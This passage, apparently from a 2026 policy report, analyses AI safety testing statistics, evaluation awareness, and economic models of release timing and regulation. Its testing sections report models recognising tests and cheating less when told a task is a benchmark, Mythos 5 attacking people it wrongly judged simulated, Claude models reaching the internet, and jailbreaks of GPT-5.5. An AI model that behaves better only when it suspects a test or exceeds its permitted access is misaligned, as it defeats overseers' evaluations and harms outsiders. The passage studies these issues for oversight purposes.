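Other sources support the results on injuries. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group, examined about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. Its researchers read the crash reports and counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that the rate of such crashes was 68% lower than for human drivers, and the rate of those with injuries was 81% lower. The overall reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco. IIHS had to rely on mileage that Waymo publishes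 voluntarily. Other companies do not publish theirs, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates.

Insurance records provide similar evidence. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles that found 92% fewer bodily injury claims. It also reports that Waymo had driven 170.7 million miles by the end of 2025, so the fleet drove more than 90 million miles in the next six months. At that pace, 275 million miles would take about a year and a half. But Waymo gathered this evidence while running a public taxi service, after regulators had let its cars onto the road.

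The comparison covers only surface streets, and hundreds of millions of miles on them revealed little about how the cars would handle a freeway closure. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo from operating driverless cars on freeways after three of them entered a closed construction zone and another tried to get around police cars that were slowing traffic (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). Nobody was hurt. Waymo had already tried to fix the problem earlier that year, when it recalled 3,871 vehicles because they might drive into closed freeway lanes (InsideEVs, *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis*).

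Bryan Reimer, a researcher at MIT quoted by Sataua, also points out that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so older versions of the system drove some of the miles. Waymo combines the miles from different versions because smaller samples would give less certain results. A peer-reviewed paper on its first 7.1 million miles, summarised in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), found 80% fewer crashes with injuries, close to the latest figure, so the changes do not seem to have made the cars much worse on surface streets.

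### Counting the runs of an AI agent

Testers can run many copies of an AI agent at once. If 1,000 copies work on hour-long tasks for 30 days, the most time the June executive order gives the US government, they complete 720,000 runs. If none of the runs fails, the failure rate is below 3/720,000, or about 4 in a million. This is a strong result, but a model that does 100 million such tasks a week could still fail about 400 of them.

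Longer tasks leave time for fewer runs:

| Length of each task | Runs by 1,000 copies in 30 days | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 720,000 | 4 in a million |
| 1 day | 30,000 | 100 in a million |
| 1 week | 4,000 | 750 in a million |
| 30 days | 1,000 | 3,000 in a million |

As developers give agents longer jobs, a month of testing therefore supports a weaker claim about each job.

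The bound also assumes that the tests are independent. Testers could reach 720,000 runs by writing 720 scenarios and running each one 1,000 times. If all runs of a scenario give the same result, the 720,000 runs count as 720 tests and the bound rises to about 0.4%. Usually the results are similar but not identical. A rough correction from survey statistics divides the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of runs per scenario and r is the correlation between them. With a correlation of 0.1, the 720,000 runs count as about 7,100 tests, and the bound becomes about a hundred times weaker. New scenarios usually add more evidence than repeats, but someone has to write and check them.

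Testers also have to notice the failures. If a grader, which is often another AI model, detects a share s of them, the bound becomes 3/(n × s). A grader that misses half the failures doubles the bound to about 8 in a million. More runs will not reveal a kind of failure that the grader never detects.

Anthropic faced this problem when it searched old test transcripts for incidents like four it already knew about, in which its Claude models had reached the real internet. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review. The search found all four incidents and no others as severe. That is reassuring, but four successes alone cannot rule out that the search misses about half of such incidents, because a search that catches only 47% of them would still find all four about 5% of the time.

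Strictly speaking, testing has to start again with each new version of a model. A developer that splits the 720,000 runs equally among four versions can claim only that each fails no more than about 17 times in a million runs. It can reuse earlier results if it has good reason to think an update did not affect the behaviour being tested. This is easier to argue for a new filter on the model's answers than for further training, which can change the model in unexpected ways.

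### When a clean record misleads

A run without a failure is evidence of safety only if the failure was possible in that run. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting outsiders in 9 of 43 runs during AISI's cyber tests in July 2026. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access. On a sealed network, the same model could have completed thousands of runs without affecting any outsider, and the formula would have given a very low bound on the failure rate. A failure rate therefore applies to a model in a particular setting, with particular tools and safeguards.

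A low failure rate is less reassuring when each failure does more harm. If each failure costs $1,000, a rate of 4 in a million adds less than half a cent to the average cost of a task. If each failure costs $10 billion, the same rate adds $40,000. Reducing the added cost to the same level as in the first case would take ten million times as many test runs without a failure, or more than 7 trillion.

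The formula also assumes that tests are a random sample of real use, but malicious users look for inputs that make a system fail. AISI's researchers took six hours to build a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, and millions of ordinary conversations might never have contained one. For misuse, the effort an attack takes is often a better measure than the failure rate. The UK government reported that the time AISI needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours between generations of models, although testers could still get past every system's safeguards.

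Tests can also understate a model's abilities, as AISI's tests of Mythos Preview probably did. Repeating a weak test thousands of times makes the result more precise but does not correct this error.

### Models that recognise a test

Frontier models can often tell when someone is testing them. The benchmark *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measures how reliably models do this and how easily they recognise particular tests. Anthropic found that in about 29% of transcripts, its model Mythos Preview privately considered the possibility that it was being tested, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*.

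For Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, Anthropic examined the model's internal activity during automated audits. In 43% of transcripts, it found signs that the model thought it was being tested and that this affected a choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, gives figures between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. A figure of 29% for Mythos Preview comes from a different measure, so it does not show how quickly models' recognition of tests is increasing.

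Discarding a random 43% of the tests would not matter much. With 720,000 clean runs, it would raise the upper bound on the failure rate only from about 4 to 7 in a million. But scenarios that offer an obvious chance to do harm may also be the easiest to recognise as tests, so the remaining runs could contain very few chances for a serious failure.

Recognising a test can change a model's behaviour in different directions. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings and restrictions in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but describing the test's purpose did. Correct and incorrect descriptions shifted the results substantially in opposite directions. Some safety tests may therefore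 make a model look more dangerous than it is.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) says Knecht and colleagues found that reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. Fable 5.2, a newer model, may be different. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave it a task designed to tempt it to cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions said that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. For Fable 5.1, the figures were 57% and 53%. This was a quick, tentative experiment on a single task, but it shows the kind of change in behaviour that would make a model look safer in a test than it is.

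A model can also mistake real people for part of a test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the July incident in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, without valid justification, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence even if the model believed nothing was real.

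The effect varies so much that testers need to measure it for each model and cannot adjust every score by a fixed amount. cheema criticises Anthropic for publishing little about the effect's size or direction for Mythos 5.2. Testers can also make their tests more realistic. AISI built a test environment that imitates a coding agent at work inside an AI company, and models in it suspected a test much less often. AISI still advises caution about its 2026 results, because models increasingly recognise tests and the tests cover only some kinds of misbehaviour.

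### How much time testers get

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given its staff and outside testers only days for safety evaluations that had previously taken months. One GPT-4 tester recalled having six months. OpenAI said it had made the process more efficient, partly by automating tests. The same month METR, a non-profit evaluator, said it had tested OpenAI's o3 in a relatively short time and with only simple tools around the model.

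Testing times in 2026 were also short. GPT-5.6, for example, spent only 13 days in its limited preview.

Developers can shorten automated testing by using more computing power. If each task takes an hour and there are no failures, running 1,000 copies of the system puts an upper bound on the failure rate of about 42 in a million after three days, 4 in a million after 30 days and 1.4 in a million after 90 days. Running 3,000 copies for 30 days gives the same bound as running 1,000 copies for 90. If a developer can pay for more copies, the formula alone is a weak argument for a long delay.

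Extra time matters more for work that people have to do, such as writing new scenarios, reading transcripts and running studies with human participants. It also lets testers check whether a fix works, which AISI could not do with the final safeguards for GPT-5.5. But some problems remain however long the tests run. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* notes that an outside evaluator declined to assess one Anthropic model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

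### Evidence from other sources

A safety case can reduce the amount of testing by dividing a claim into parts. Suppose a developer wants to show that an agent causes serious damage in fewer than one in a million tasks. Testing the whole system would take 3 million runs without a failure. If a separate monitor can block damaging actions, the developer could instead show that the agent attempts such actions in fewer than 1 in 1,000 tasks and that the monitor misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 attempts. Each part needs about 3,000 tests without a failure, although the developer can be only about 90% confident that both bounds hold.

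Multiplying the two rates works only if the monitor is no worse at catching the agent's own attempts than at catching the ones testers planted. A monitor built on the same model as the agent might share the agent's blind spots. The developer also has to test the whole monitoring system. Three days after publishing its *Alignment Risk Update* in April 2026, Anthropic clarified that its attack tests had covered only one key component of its monitoring system.

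Studying a model's internal activity can reveal things that its answers do not. Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. They then adjusted its internal activations so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. Outside evaluators may not have the access this requires. The researchers had also created the flaw themselves, and finding an unknown one is harder.

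Formal proof can cover every case, as long as its assumptions hold. Engineers can sometimes prove that a program never lets an agent open certain files or reach certain networks. They cannot yet do the same for "harmful advice", which has no precise mathematical definition. The actual setup must also match the one assumed in the proof. In Anthropic's four incidents, testers told Claude that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected.

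Simulations can provide evidence about events too rare to measure in use. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results give some evidence about deaths, which Waymo has not yet driven enough miles to measure, but they come from the company itself and depend on how realistic the simulations were.

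Developers can also learn from a model's actual use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) combines fixed tests with simulated deployment, monitoring of training and internal use, and audits designed to provoke bad behaviour. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that testing before release remains necessary but that efforts to control AI should centre on staged deployment, live monitoring and the handling of incidents. Real use quickly tests a model on the tasks people bring to it. At 100 million tasks a week, a model completes 720,000 in a little over an hour. But its failures then affect real people, so the developer has to be able to detect them and restrict the model quickly.

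## When delaying a release is worth it: economic models

Economists have built models to compare the benefits of testing a system longer with what users lose by waiting for it. The models differ on when to delay a release, largely because they are based on different assumptions about how people discover a danger and whether they can undo a release.

### A simple rule for delay

A small illustration with invented figures needs only four quantities. A month's delay costs society a benefit b. The system has a serious flaw with probability p, a month of testing finds the flaw with probability d if it exists, and releasing a flawed system causes a loss L. If the developer can repair whatever the testers find, a month's delay pays when

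p × d × L > b

Suppose b is $50 million, p is 2%, d is 50% and L is $10 billion. The delay then saves $100 million on average, twice its cost. If the developer could withdraw a faulty system quickly enough to cap the loss at $2 billion, the average saving would fall to $20 million and immediate release would be better. Delaying and releasing immediately are equally good when the loss is $5 billion.

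Each month of delay that reveals no flaw makes another month less valuable. With the $10 billion loss, a first month without a finding lowers the probability of a flaw from 2% to about 1%. A second month then saves about $50.5 million, barely more than it costs, and a third would save only about $25 million. The developer should therefore release the system after two months without a finding.

A delay can also reduce the loss even if it uncovers no flaw in the system. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) models the release of Claude Mythos Preview as a game in which early access lets defenders start repairing their software while attackers still have only the previous generation of models.

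### Waiting for evidence

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) examines how quickly an economy should adopt a technology that speeds up growth but might prove disastrous. In the model, each sector uses either an old technology or a new one that improves faster. If the new technology is dangerous, a disaster strikes at a random date, and some sectors already using it cannot switch back. Those sectors then suffer damage in proportion to the technology's power, because a more capable system does more harm when misused.

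Society learns by waiting, since each year without a disaster makes it less likely that the technology is dangerous. A sector should switch when

extra output now > μ × λ × η × (loss from being stuck)

Here μ is the current probability that the new technology is dangerous, λ is the yearly rate at which a disaster would strike if it is, and η is the probability that the sector could not switch back. The last term is the present value of all the losses that would follow. As years pass without a disaster, μ falls and the new technology's advantage over the old one grows, so the least dangerous sectors switch first and others follow. Switching every sector at once would leave many of them unable to switch back if a disaster struck.

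In their numerical example, the new technology has a 20% chance of being dangerous, and if it is, a disaster arrives after 20 years on average. Half of the sectors using it would then be unable to switch back to the old technology, and would suffer damage worth one to five times their output. The estimated chance that the technology is dangerous falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster, and to about 3% after 40. If the old technology grows by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%, the optimal time to full adoption is about 40 years. It rises to almost 60 years if the new one grows by 3.8%.

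Faster growth is a reason for slower adoption, partly because a later disaster would involve a more powerful technology. Faster growth also places more of the technology's value in the distant future, so a delay of a few years sacrifices relatively little of it. With these figures, the faster-growing technology should start to spread sooner, around year 9 rather than year 18, but take longer to reach every sector.

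The result depends on some strong assumptions. The damage from a disaster must outweigh the technology's benefits in every sector, and the effect can reverse if the damage is smaller. The 60-year case also uses a growth rate just below Acemoglu and Lensman's 4% discount rate, and in their model the best level of adoption falls to zero as the two rates converge. Their figures describe adoption across a whole economy, so they do not imply that a developer should delay a chatbot's release by decades.

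Companies left to themselves adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. Sectors may also adopt it in the wrong order. For example, a social media platform might profit from AI-generated disinformation that harms democracy, and so adopt the technology before a sector where it is safer.

A tax on each sector, equal to the expected damage its companies would not pay for, would correct both problems, but the government would need to know the likely damage in every sector. A single tax rate for the whole economy can delay adoption but cannot change the order in which sectors switch. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore consider barring the most dangerous sectors from using the technology until a set date while leaving the rest free. A well-chosen ban improves on having no rule, and combining it with a uniform tax generally works better than either alone.

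### Learning from use

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns at the same rate however many sectors use the technology. Gans (2024) calls this "lab learning" in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*. In Gans's own model, the probability of discovering a real harm equals the share of the economy using the technology, so society learns nothing if nobody uses it.

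The table shows the best level of adoption in the first period of Gans's two-period model, using invented figures. Using the technology everywhere for one period brings a benefit of 1 but causes damage of 4 if it is harmful. Results in the second period count for 90% as much as those in the first, and a laboratory detects a real harm half the time. Without a chance to learn, society should adopt the technology only if the probability of harm is below 25%.

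| Probability of harm | Learning from use, reversible | Learning from use, irreversible | Lab learning, reversible | Lab learning, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100% | 69% | 100% | 0% |
| 26% | 100% | 47% | 0% | 0% |
| 30% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

At a 30% probability of harm, full adoption loses an average of 0.2 in the first period. It also reveals whether the technology is safe, and the 70% chance that society can keep using it is worth 0.63. Faster adoption is therefore worthwhile if society can abandon the technology after a bad result; otherwise, the best choice is not to start.

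The two papers therefore differ on whether evidence of harm depends on use. Irreversibility matters in both, but when people can learn about harm only by using a technology, even a cautious government may have reason to allow some use.

Which assumption fits AI better depends on the harm. Gans thinks laboratory tests work well when a product behaves the same way outside the laboratory, and less well when people change their behaviour in response to it. For instance, testers can measure whether a model completes a simulated cyberattack, but not how years of access to it will change how students learn.

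Reversibility is also harder to judge than it looks, because withdrawing a model may not undo its effects. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that schools might be unable to give up language models even after finding that the models harm learning.

In *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), society learns both by developing a technology further and by waiting, and restraint now preserves the option to stop later. The paper argues for speed limits that adapt as evidence arrives, and shows that they work even when the regulator does not know how a company learns or what it wants. It also judges the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on large AI experiments to have been premature, because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm. That outcome is only weak evidence that the risk was small, since a gamble with a 5% chance of disaster ends well 95% of the time.

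Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose a two-stage approval process. A regulator first decides whether to allow immediate release or require a trial in a sandbox, a restricted setting where it can gather evidence. After the trial, it either approves the system for public release or requires its withdrawal. In their model, this process produces the best outcome for society, while taxes on expected harm do not. Developers disagree about the risks and the regulator cannot observe what each one believes, so it cannot set a tax that leads all of them to the right decision.

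The value of a delay also depends on what researchers do during it. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) compares rules for slowing AI development under ten sets of assumptions about how safety research works. Requiring a minimum amount of safety research lowered the probability of catastrophe by 15 to 71 percentage points. Pausing development while safety research continued lowered it by 21 to 68 points. The effect of risk ceilings ranged from a 24-point increase to a 74-point reduction. Rules that shifted computing power into safety research early reduced risk more consistently than rules that delayed development at a late stage.

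### Waiting for safer driverless cars

Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND estimated what it would cost to wait for nearly perfect driverless cars. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) compares two of their scenarios for the United States:

| | Early introduction | Late introduction |
|---|---|---|
| First sales to consumers | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at that point | 10% safer than the average human driver | Nearly perfect |
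| Time until they drive 80% of all miles | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

In the early scenario, self-driving cars become about 90% safer than human drivers by 2035. Waiting leads to 520,000 more deaths, even though buyers adopt the better cars faster. Kalra and Groves ran 500 scenarios with different rates of improvement and adoption. Early introduction saved more lives in the long run in every scenario, and in most it also saved more in the near term.

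They assume, like Gans, that the cars improve faster when more people use them. Waymo's record since then only partly supports this. Its taxis learned on public roads, but they were having far fewer injury crashes than human drivers when the fleet was only a few thousand vehicles, long before most Americans could buy a driverless car. Much of the learning can apparently come from limited use. A regulator would also have struggled to confirm by test driving that a car was only 10% safer.

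Kalra thought the right moment to start selling the cars probably lay between the two scenarios. She did not recommend selling them as soon as they were slightly better than people, because a public backlash after a crash might halt the industry and lead to more deaths than waiting would. RAND disclosed that her husband had co-founded a company developing driverless vehicles, and said that neither he nor his employers had influenced the work.

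Koopman and Widen object to judging driverless cars by the net number of lives saved. They argue that the cars must also avoid negligent driving, follow industry safety standards and not shift risk onto vulnerable people. For example, if a new fleet prevented 1,000 deaths among car passengers but caused 200 more among pedestrians, it would save 800 lives on net, but the pedestrians would have good reason to object.

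This kind of calculation is harder for a general-purpose AI model. A self-driving car can be compared with the record of human drivers, and most crashes harm only a few people. A language model does many kinds of work for which there is no comparable record, and a single weakness can affect all its users at once.

### Economic growth and the risk of extinction

Some AI researchers fear that advanced AI could kill everyone. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asked how much of this risk is worth taking for faster economic growth. In his simplest model, using AI for T years multiplies consumption per person by e^(gT), where g is the growth rate, and humanity survives with probability e^(−δT), where δ is the yearly risk of extinction.

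The answer depends on how much people value extra consumption once they are already rich. Jones uses a standard utility function, which turns consumption c into a measure of well-being:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or ū + log c when γ = 1

Death counts as zero, and the constant ū makes being alive worth more than that. The parameter γ sets how quickly the gains from extra consumption shrink. When γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, without limit. When γ is 2 or more, the gains shrink so fast that well-being can never exceed ū, even with infinite consumption.

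Society should keep using the technology until

u(c) / (u′(c) × c) = g/δ

where u′(c) is the extra well-being from a little more consumption. The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. It is about 6 in the United States today, because people value a year of life at about $250,000 and consume about $40,000 a year. If AI raises growth to 10% a year and carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction, the right side is 10. People should therefore continue until they are rich enough for a year of life to be worth ten years of consumption.

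| γ | Years of use | Increase in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2% instead, the right side falls to 5. This is below 6, so society should not use the technology at all for any of these values of γ. Jones calls both risk figures "completely made up", so the table shows how sensitive the answer is, but governments cannot use it to decide how much risk to accept.

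A second version treats extinction as a single gamble taken when AI arrives. If AI raises growth to 10% and γ is 2, the gamble is worthwhile only if the risk is below 4.9%. Even infinite consumption would raise that limit only to 7.1%. But if AI also halved the ordinary death rate, raising life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, the limit at 10% growth would rise to 29%. Longer lives and extinction risk both affect how many years people live, so the benefit of living longer does not shrink as people grow richer.

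Many people would reject the model's assumption that a 10% chance of everyone dying is no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. If extinction is worse because it also prevents future generations, the acceptable risk could be much lower. The calculation also leaves out spending on safety. Jones notes that it may be best to delay AI while researchers can still reduce the risk, and that calculations like his apply once researchers can no longer do so.

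### Why competing companies may test too little

Competition can make a company release a system even when delay would be better for society. In the opening illustration, a month's delay saved $100 million and cost $50 million. If the company would pay only $1 billion of the $10 billion loss, its expected saving from the delay is $10 million. If the delay would also cost it $80 million as customers left for a rival, it releases the system immediately.

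*Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026), a preliminary paper, models release timing as a race between two companies whose products become better and safer with time. The first to release gets the larger share of the market. If both plan to release on the same day, each can gain by releasing slightly earlier, and the other then has the same reason to move earlier still. If the first to release gets 70% of the market, the race stops only when 70% of the market with an unfinished product is worth no more than 30% with a better one. Both companies would prefer to wait longer, but neither can trust the other to do so.

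Qi finds that a minimum safety standard, set at the right level, can move the release to the best date for society. A fixed waiting period makes things worse. If the companies would have released after 12 months and the law adds a three-month review, they submit their products after nine months and still release at month 12, but with a less safe version.

The second result holds only if development stops during the review. But a system can become safer during a waiting period, as when Anthropic trained a new safeguard in June 2026 while Fable 5 was off the market. Qi also assumes that a better model is a safer one, whereas a model that is better at finding software flaws can be more dangerous if misused. The case for a standard depends on regulators being able to measure safety. Qi cites the delayed European standards as an example of how a requirement that nobody can define precisely may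 just become another delay.

Qi finds that companies' promises to wait for each other hold only if everyone can see when someone breaks them. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a commitment to pause development or delay releases if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for Anthropic to stop if rivals carried on.

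More competitors make the race worse in Qi's model, but together they may also find more dangers. *Regulation and responsible innovation* (2026), by Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, models companies that must divide their resources between developing a product and investigating its harms. Each company investigates less when it has rivals, but the total can still rise. For example, if a monopolist had a 30% chance of finding a harm and three competitors each had a 15% chance, at least one of the three would find it about 39% of the time. The total rises when luck largely decides who wins the market, because a company then loses little by investigating. The public benefits only if what one company finds also applies to its rivals' products.

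The threat of penalties can also discourage investigation. Figueroa and colleagues consider a regulator that can fine a company only after someone has proved harm. If the regulator would otherwise allow the product, a company that looks for harm can only expose itself to a fine. They find that trying to make the regulator's own decisions efficient can remove the company's reason to investigate. They would make companies mainly responsible for investigating when this hardly slows innovation, and regulators when it would slow innovation a great deal and regulators can assess harm cheaply.

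### How weak rules can lower safety

For many AI products, one company develops a general-purpose model and a specialist company adapts it for a use such as medical screening. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) found that a weak safety rule for the specialist alone can make the final product less safe than it would be with no rule. The study later appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PYMNTS, *Study Warns Weak AI Rules Can Make Technology Less Safe*).

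In the model, the developer first invests in safety and the specialist then adds to it. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the two companies share the revenue. The table shows a simple case with equal costs and an equal split of revenue, in arbitrary units.

| Rule | Safety added by developer | Safety added by specialist | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
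| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Specialist must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.005 |
| Developer must reach 0.5 and specialist 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Under the weak rule, the developer can stop investing because the specialist has to reach 0.49 anyway and still makes a tiny profit. Safety falls slightly, and the specialist pays the whole cost. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak rule will have this effect however the two companies divide the revenue, as long as both get a share. But in this simple version, a rule that demands at least as much safety as the market already provides cannot lower safety.

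Safety rules that bind both companies can make the product safer and raise both companies' profits. Each would gain if both invested more in safety, but without a law neither can trust the other to do so. The higher profits depend on customers recognising safety and paying for it. If customers cannot tell a safe product from an unsafe one, or if the harm falls on other people, stricter rules may still be worthwhile, but the companies will probably lose money.

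The result is a warning for governments that prefer to regulate AI at the point of use, as Britain does. PYMNTS notes that American states have also concentrated on uses such as employment and health care. These rules are not necessarily weak, and a hospital can contractually require its supplier to do safety work. Legislators could check whether developers cut safety spending after such a law takes effect.

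### What someone would have to measure

A regulator would need to estimate the quantities in any of these models before using it to set policy. Researchers could measure some of those quantities now, at least roughly.

| Quantity | Possible way to estimate it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a serious flaw at release | Count serious flaws that people found in earlier models after release | A new model may fail in new ways |
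| Share of flaws that another month of testing finds | Plant flaws and count how many the testers find | Real flaws may be harder to find |
| Benefit lost through a month's delay | Compare people who get access early with similar people who get it later | Rival products may fill part of the gap |
| Size of the loss, and who bears it | Study incident reports and insurance claims | The worst losses have never happened |
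| How much people learn before and after release | Record when and how someone discovered each known harm | Some harms go unnoticed |
| Speed and cost of reversing a release | Study past withdrawals | Nobody can recall downloaded copies |
| Advantage of releasing first | Compare sales after closely timed launches | Better products may also come out first |

Small errors in the first two quantities can change the decision. With a $10 billion loss and a 50% chance of finding the flaw, a month's delay saves an expected $10 million if the probability of a flaw is 0.2% and $250 million if it is 5%. The delay costs $50 million, so it is worth it only in the second case. A regulator unsure of the probability would learn more from estimating it better than from building a more elaborate model.

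Other inputs are partly value judgements, such as how much weight to give future generations, whether extinction is worse than the same expected number of deaths, and how much extra consumption matters to people who are already rich. In Jones's example, raising γ from 1 to 2 cuts the acceptable risk of extinction from 33% to 4%, and no test of an AI system can show which γ a government should use.

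## What safety rules have cost innovation so far

Researchers have measured what happened to invention, output and profits after governments regulated medicines, privacy and employment. They have much less evidence about AI, and none of the rules they studied is much like the checks on frontier models that legislators are debating.

Safety rules can have four effects that people often confuse. A rule can impose a fixed cost, such as an audit that costs the same for a company with ten customers as for one with ten million. It can delay a product. It can leave companies unsure what the law will later require of them. It can also change the direction of research, for instance by making a safer design more profitable than a faster one. These effects need different remedies. A subsidy might help a small company pay for an audit, but it would not shorten the wait for a licence.

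### Losing access to a product, or getting it late

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT on 1 April 2023, citing privacy concerns, and lifted the ban late that month after OpenAI responded. The ban was sudden and affected only Italy, so economists could compare Italians with their neighbours.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, reported that Italian programmers' output fell by around 50% in the first two working days after Italy banned ChatGPT, but the drop disappeared within days. The figure came from a narrow measure on GitHub, where programmers store and share code. Among users who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of publishing a finished version of a program on a given day fell by 1.2 percentage points, from an average of 2.4%. Broader measures of their output did not change significantly, and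 users without a listed organisation showed no clear effect.

Kreitmeir and Raschky have since replaced that paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024). They followed more than 36,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain for four working days before the ban and four after it. They subtracted the change in the other countries from the change in Italy, a method called difference-in-differences. Users produced something on about 23% of days, and the ban had no significant effect on that share. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 4% to a rise of about 9%, so a general collapse in output is very unlikely.

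Less experienced users, those who had joined GitHub in 2017 or later, became about 8% more likely to produce something, although this estimate is only weakly significant. Project owners also accepted more of their suggested changes, and this result is firmer. Experienced users resolved fewer reported problems. Kreitmeir and Raschky suspect that ChatGPT had been giving beginners faulty code without their realising it, but they cannot rule out that it had just distracted them.

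The study covers only a few days, and programmers could get around the ban or switch to another AI tool. Models have also become much better at programming since 2023, so losing access to one now would probably be a bigger loss.

Investors expected greater harm. *How Italy's ChatGPT ban hurt businesses, economy*, an article from Washington University in St. Louis, reports that Italian companies in the industries most exposed to the technology had stock returns 8.7% below those of similar companies. This is compatible with the small change in programmers' output, because share prices reflect expectations and nobody knew at first how long the ban would last. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues found in *The impact of generative AI on information processing* that Italian financial analysts issued fewer earnings forecasts during the ban than foreign analysts covering the same companies.

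The record of delay is much longer for medicines. Around 1960 the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. Most were born outside the United States, where a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had delayed the drug's approval by asking for more evidence. In 1962 Congress began requiring manufacturers to prove that new drugs worked. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that this law had cut the number of new drugs by more than half. But new drugs also became scarcer in other countries, so the law probably explains only part of the fall.

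Delay depends on an agency's staffing as well as its standards. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees and use the money to hire more reviewers. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the faster approvals had gained patients well over 100,000 years of life, while patients had lost at most about 56,000 years to drugs that the agency approved in this period and later withdrew.

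Ariel Stern found in 2017 that the first medical device of its kind took 7.2 months (34%) longer to win approval than later ones. Approval went faster once the FDA had published objective guidelines for that type of device.

A similar delay would take up more of an AI product's useful life than a drug's. A drug can sell for many years, but 7.2 months is longer than the gap between Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.2. The release delays of 2026 lasted less than three weeks and affected too few models to support firm conclusions about innovation.

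### What compliance costs

In 2021 newspapers reported that the EU's AI Act could cost the European economy more than €30 billion by 2025. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, calculated the figure from an estimate that compliance would add 17% to the cost of an AI system, which it apparently multiplied by all expected investment in AI.

The 17% came from research that the think tank CEPS led for the European Commission. CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) objected that the main duties applied only to high-risk systems, which it assumed were 10% of the total. That correction alone reduces €30 billion to about €3 billion. The 17% also applied only to a company that was not already doing any of the required work, whereas most companies would at least check that their systems were accurate.

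Estimates for a single company vary just as widely:

| Source | What it covers | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| Commission, 2021 | High-risk systems, for a company that already follows standard business procedures | Up to about €10,000, plus €3,000–7,500 for verification in some cases |
| CEPS, 2021 | A new quality management system, for a company without one | €193,000–330,000, plus €71,400 a year |
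| Interviews with European AI organisations, 2025 | Expected costs of meeting the standards | €100,000–300,000 a year |

The Commission's figure covers only the extra work a well-organised company would have to do, while the interviewed companies also counted staff they expected to hire. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) acknowledges that reliable calculations of what businesses were paying did not yet exist, because most of the Act had not taken effect.

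For *European AI Standards*, Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025) interviewed 23 organisations with between 5 and 4,000 employees. Most said that a company typically needs 12 months to implement one technical standard, even with outside help. They expected to have only six to eight months between the publication of the AI Act's standards and the original deadline. About 35 standards were in preparation. Some start-ups expected their founders or managers to spend 10–20% of their time on the standards.

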